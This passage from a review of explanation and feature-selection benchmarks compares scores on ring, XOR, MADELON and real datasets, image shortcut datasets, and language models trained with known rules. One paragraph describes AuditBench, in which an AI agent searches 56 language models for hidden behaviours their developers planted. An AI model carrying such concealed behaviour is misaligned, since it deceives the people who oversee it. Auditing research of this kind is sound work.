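Passemiers and colleagues also ran their methods on 11 datasets from earlier studies, including MADELON. On every dataset, they graded each method by how well a random forest predicted from the features it ranked highest. The score combines the area under the ROC curve with a similar measure that focuses on the positive class, and a perfect score is 1. The last column gives each method's average rank among the 21 methods across the 11 datasets.

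| Method | MADELON | DEXTER | DOROTHEA | GISETTE | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.840 | 0.995 | 6.3 |
| LassoNet | 0.950 | 0.977 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 7.2 |
| Input×gradient | 0.653 | 0.981 | 0.840 | 0.995 | 7.5 |
| Relief | 0.943 | 0.972 | timed out | 0.995 | 9.5 |
| Mutual information | 0.832 | 0.981 | 0.836 | 0.995 | 9.8 |
| Saliency | 0.613 | 0.979 | 0.813 | 0.995 | 11.0 |
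| TreeSHAP | 0.965 | 0.978 | 0.219 | 0.995 | 14.0 |
| mRMR | 0.643 | timed out | timed out | 0.995 | 14.4 |

Random forests stayed in first place, but TreeSHAP and mRMR, which had done very well on most of the artificial targets, fell to the lower part of the ranking. Input×gradient came third, although it had done poorly on the ring.

These ranks are less informative than they seem, because on ten of the 11 datasets the researchers kept at least half of all the features, so a method could rank them badly and still keep enough useful ones. GISETTE, where the task is to tell handwritten fours from nines, is an extreme case. Neekhra and colleagues found that 90 random features out of 5,000 matched the full set. Passemiers and colleagues kept 3,500, and all 21 methods scored 0.994 or 0.995. On most of the datasets, the ranks depend largely on differences in the third decimal place of the scores.

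Two other choices affect the order. The scoring classifier was a random forest, which may favour features that forests can use. And any method that ran for more than three days on a dataset got the lowest rank for it. mRMR timed out twice, but even if both time-outs counted as 21st place, its average rank on the other nine datasets would still be about 12.9. TreeSHAP also timed out twice, and it scored 0.272 on COIL-20, a set of photographs of objects, where nearly every other method scored 0.999 or more. The forest's own ranking, which comes from the same forest as TreeSHAP's, scored 1.000. With half of the pixels still available, TreeSHAP's low score looks more like a fault in the run than the result of a poor ranking.

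MADELON is the only dataset that clearly separates the methods, and it is artificial. Its points form 32 clusters at the corners of a five-dimensional cube, and each cluster has a random label, according to the University of California, Irvine, which hosts the dataset (UCI, 2008). The five coordinates and 15 linear combinations of them are relevant, and the other 480 features are noise. This structure resembles a larger XOR, whose four quarters correspond to the corners of a square. The researchers kept only 20 features. All ten attribution methods scored between 0.606 and 0.653 and, together with mRMR, took the bottom 11 places.

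The attribution methods also did poorly on MADELON, another artificial dataset with many irrelevant features, but not on the real datasets. mRMR, which failed on XOR, failed on MADELON too. It penalizes features that repeat each other, which may have hurt it there because most of MADELON's relevant features do. Plain mutual information, which has no such penalty, scored 0.832.

These scores measure prediction, so they don't test explanations directly. On MADELON, the saliency maps may have correctly described a network that had fitted noise.

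### The same benchmark a year and a half earlier

The 2023 preprint and the 2024 article used the same four ring and XOR targets, so the differences between their results show how much the scores depend on settings. The table gives the best-*p* scores for methods whose networks are designed to select features, with the preprint's scores first.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
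| DeepPINK | 17.4 → 21.2 | 17.4 → 34.1 | 20.4 → 21.2 | 28.1 → 48.3 |
| FSNet | 21.2 → 20.5 | 31.1 → 18.2 | 25.4 → 21.2 | 33.3 → 25.3 |
| CancelOut (sigmoid) | 21.2 → 34.1 | 67.4 → 60.6 | 35.8 → 37.5 | 58.6 → 55.8 |
| CancelOut (softmax) | 14.4 → 26.5 | 22.0 → 31.8 | 18.8 → 24.6 | 30.0 → 40.3 |

FSNet beat DeepPINK on all four targets in the preprint, but in the article DeepPINK won on three and tied on the fourth. On DAG, the benchmark's dataset with correlated features, DeepPINK's area under the ROC curve rose from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 70.4%, not far behind the random forest's 75.4%. The researchers had weakened the penalty on large weights in the network that several methods share, and they may have changed other settings too. DeepPINK could probably do better still. The article reports that removing one of its layers stabilised its training on XOR, but the researchers left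 this version out of the comparison because it was unclear how to compute the feature scores without that layer.

A change of settings can move a single method's score by 20 points, so a gap of 10 or 15 between two of these methods can't establish that one is better. Random forests, TreeSHAP, LassoNet and Relief have the same scores in both versions to one decimal place, probably because nobody ran them again. If so, the match isn't evidence that their results are robust. The large gaps are still convincing. On the ring, for example, forests scored 100%, while no network-based method exceeded 35% in either version.

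### Should the data be real?

In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) object to tests of this kind and cite the preprint as an example. They argue that real tables seldom contain columns of pure noise, and that such columns are relatively easy to filter out. They took 12 real datasets and added three kinds of extra features: random noise, copies of original features with noise added ("corrupted"), and products of two original features ("second-order"). They then selected as many features as the original dataset had, trained a network on them and measured how well it predicted.

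The table shows average ranks among nine options for a plain network when three quarters of the features were extra. Lower is better.

| Selection method | Random | Corrupted | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Lasso | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.17 |
| XGBoost | 2.08 | 2.58 | 5.00 |
| Random forest | 2.91 | 4.92 | 5.08 |
| LassoNet | 4.75 | 4.33 | 4.83 |
| Linear test of one feature at a time | 2.50 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
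| No selection | 7.41 | 7.58 | 4.92 |

(XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees. Deep Lasso, which Cherepanova and colleagues introduced in the same paper, penalises a network during training for being sensitive to many features.)

The best method depends on what the irrelevant features are like. The linear test did nearly as well as any other method when they were random noise, although it would be useless on a ring or an XOR. It did very badly when they were corrupted copies, which still have a linear relation to the outcome.

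The claim by Cherepanova and colleagues that noise is easy to filter out seems to contradict the benchmark of Passemiers and colleagues, but the two used very different amounts of noise. Cherepanova and colleagues added at most three noise columns per original column, mostly to large datasets. The widest ring table in the other benchmark has 1,023 decoys per relevant feature and only 1,000 rows. Noise can be much harder to filter out with so many decoys and so few rows.

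One finding did carry over to real data. Random columns hurt plain networks more than they hurt boosted trees. On a gesture recognition dataset with 75% noise columns, a plain network was 41.7% accurate with all the features and 61.0% accurate with only the features a random forest had selected. But a transformer designed for tables handled noise about as well as the trees, so not all neural networks have this weakness.

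Pretrained networks also seem to hold up well when noise is added to their data. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), padding 49 real datasets with noise lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.845 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.821. Hu and Ghelichi found that TabPFN also stayed accurate when they added correlated features or wrong labels to artificial tables. The failures of a small network trained from scratch on 1,000 rows are therefore a poor guide to how pretrained networks behave.

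The case for artificial data is that real data come without a known answer. Cherepanova and colleagues know which columns they added, but not which of the original columns matter. They accept that a product of two features may be a good choice, so they grade by predictive performance. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good predictor, but it can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that checking a network by intervention is also harder on real data, because the altered inputs may be unlike its training data.

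Attempts to define correct explanations for real data can introduce bias. OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanations, treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) objects that these coefficients are the same for every data point, so the benchmark favours gradient methods and LIME, which can recover them exactly. A method that reports how a feature's contribution varies from point to point would score lower for doing so.

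### Known answers in realistic images

Ring and XOR tables leave out much of what makes modern networks hard to explain. Their columns are already the right features, but an image classifier has to build useful features from pixels, which have no fixed meaning, and a language model has to build them from words. Recent work tries to add some of this difficulty to tests while keeping a known answer.

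*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a dataset that pastes pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds at random sizes, angles and positions. Each garment's outline is known, so it can serve as the data-level ground truth. The images also contain a shortcut, either a coloured patch, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, depending on the version.

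One test set has the same shortcut as the training data, and in the other the shortcut is random. Comparing accuracy on the two sets shows whether the network relies on the shortcut, without using an explanation method. With ten classes and a shortcut that matches the class in 95% of images, a network that uses only the shortcut would be about 95% accurate on the first set and 10% on the second, while one that uses only the garment would do equally well on both. If accuracy falls sharply on the second set, a faithful explanation should highlight the shortcut.

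*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) takes a similar step from toy to medical images. An older test adds a small patch to the corners of pictures of handwritten digits, and the new one, DecoyDERM, adapts the idea to colour images of skin lesions. (The "decoys" in its name are shortcuts that help predict the label, unlike the decoys in ring and XOR tables.)

### Known answers in language models

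Researchers can also train a known rule into a large pretrained model. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give set weights to the attributes of the options they chose between. The researchers then used the models' decisions to estimate the weights each model actually used. These estimates had correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had largely worked, though not perfectly.

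When the researchers asked the models which weights they used, the answers could be compared with the weights the models actually used rather than the intended ones. This avoids the blame problem in the ring and XOR tests. The researchers also asked the original models, which had not learned the weights. Those answers correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not simply guessing sensible answers.

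A planted rule may still be easier or harder to find than one that a model picks up in ordinary training. *AuditBench* (2026) has 56 language models with hidden behaviours and an AI agent that uses various tools to look for them. The agent succeeded more often when the developers had planted the behaviour with synthetic documents than when they had used demonstrations. Some tools that did well in isolation failed to help the agent. *WeightBench* (2026) covers a wider range of network sizes, with 42 tasks on networks from about 2,000 to 7 billion weights. In one task, an AI agent sees only how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and has to work out what concept the model learned.

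The argument most similar to the ring and XOR one concerns sparse autoencoders, which try to split a language model's internal activations into separate features, only a few of them active at a time. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features packed into 768 dimensions. Because each feature is a straight direction, as the autoencoders assume, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test". They argue that autoencoders that fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to work on real models.

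The best autoencoders reached an F₁ score of about 0.88 at detecting when a feature was active. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.974, which proves that the activations contained the information needed to do better. But the shape of the features is the only respect in which the artificial activations are certain to be simpler than real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has or how much those features overlap, so the benchmark could be harder than real data in other respects, as the widest ring tables may be.

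Several patterns from real language models reappear in the benchmark's artificial data, which is a kind of evidence that the ring and XOR tests lack. For example, the Matryoshka autoencoder reconstructs activations poorly but finds features well in both settings. These patterns were already known, so the evidence would be more convincing if the benchmark had predicted a new one that researchers then found in a real model.

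The rankings also depend on settings, as they did for DeepPINK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the true features best. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on the same benchmark with different settings and a slightly different measure, and Matryoshka came last. Its similarity to the true features was 0.31 or 0.38, depending on how many units could be active, compared with 0.64 or 0.83 for the best type. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the artificial features to check whether the scores that researchers rely on for real language models go up when an autoencoder is better.
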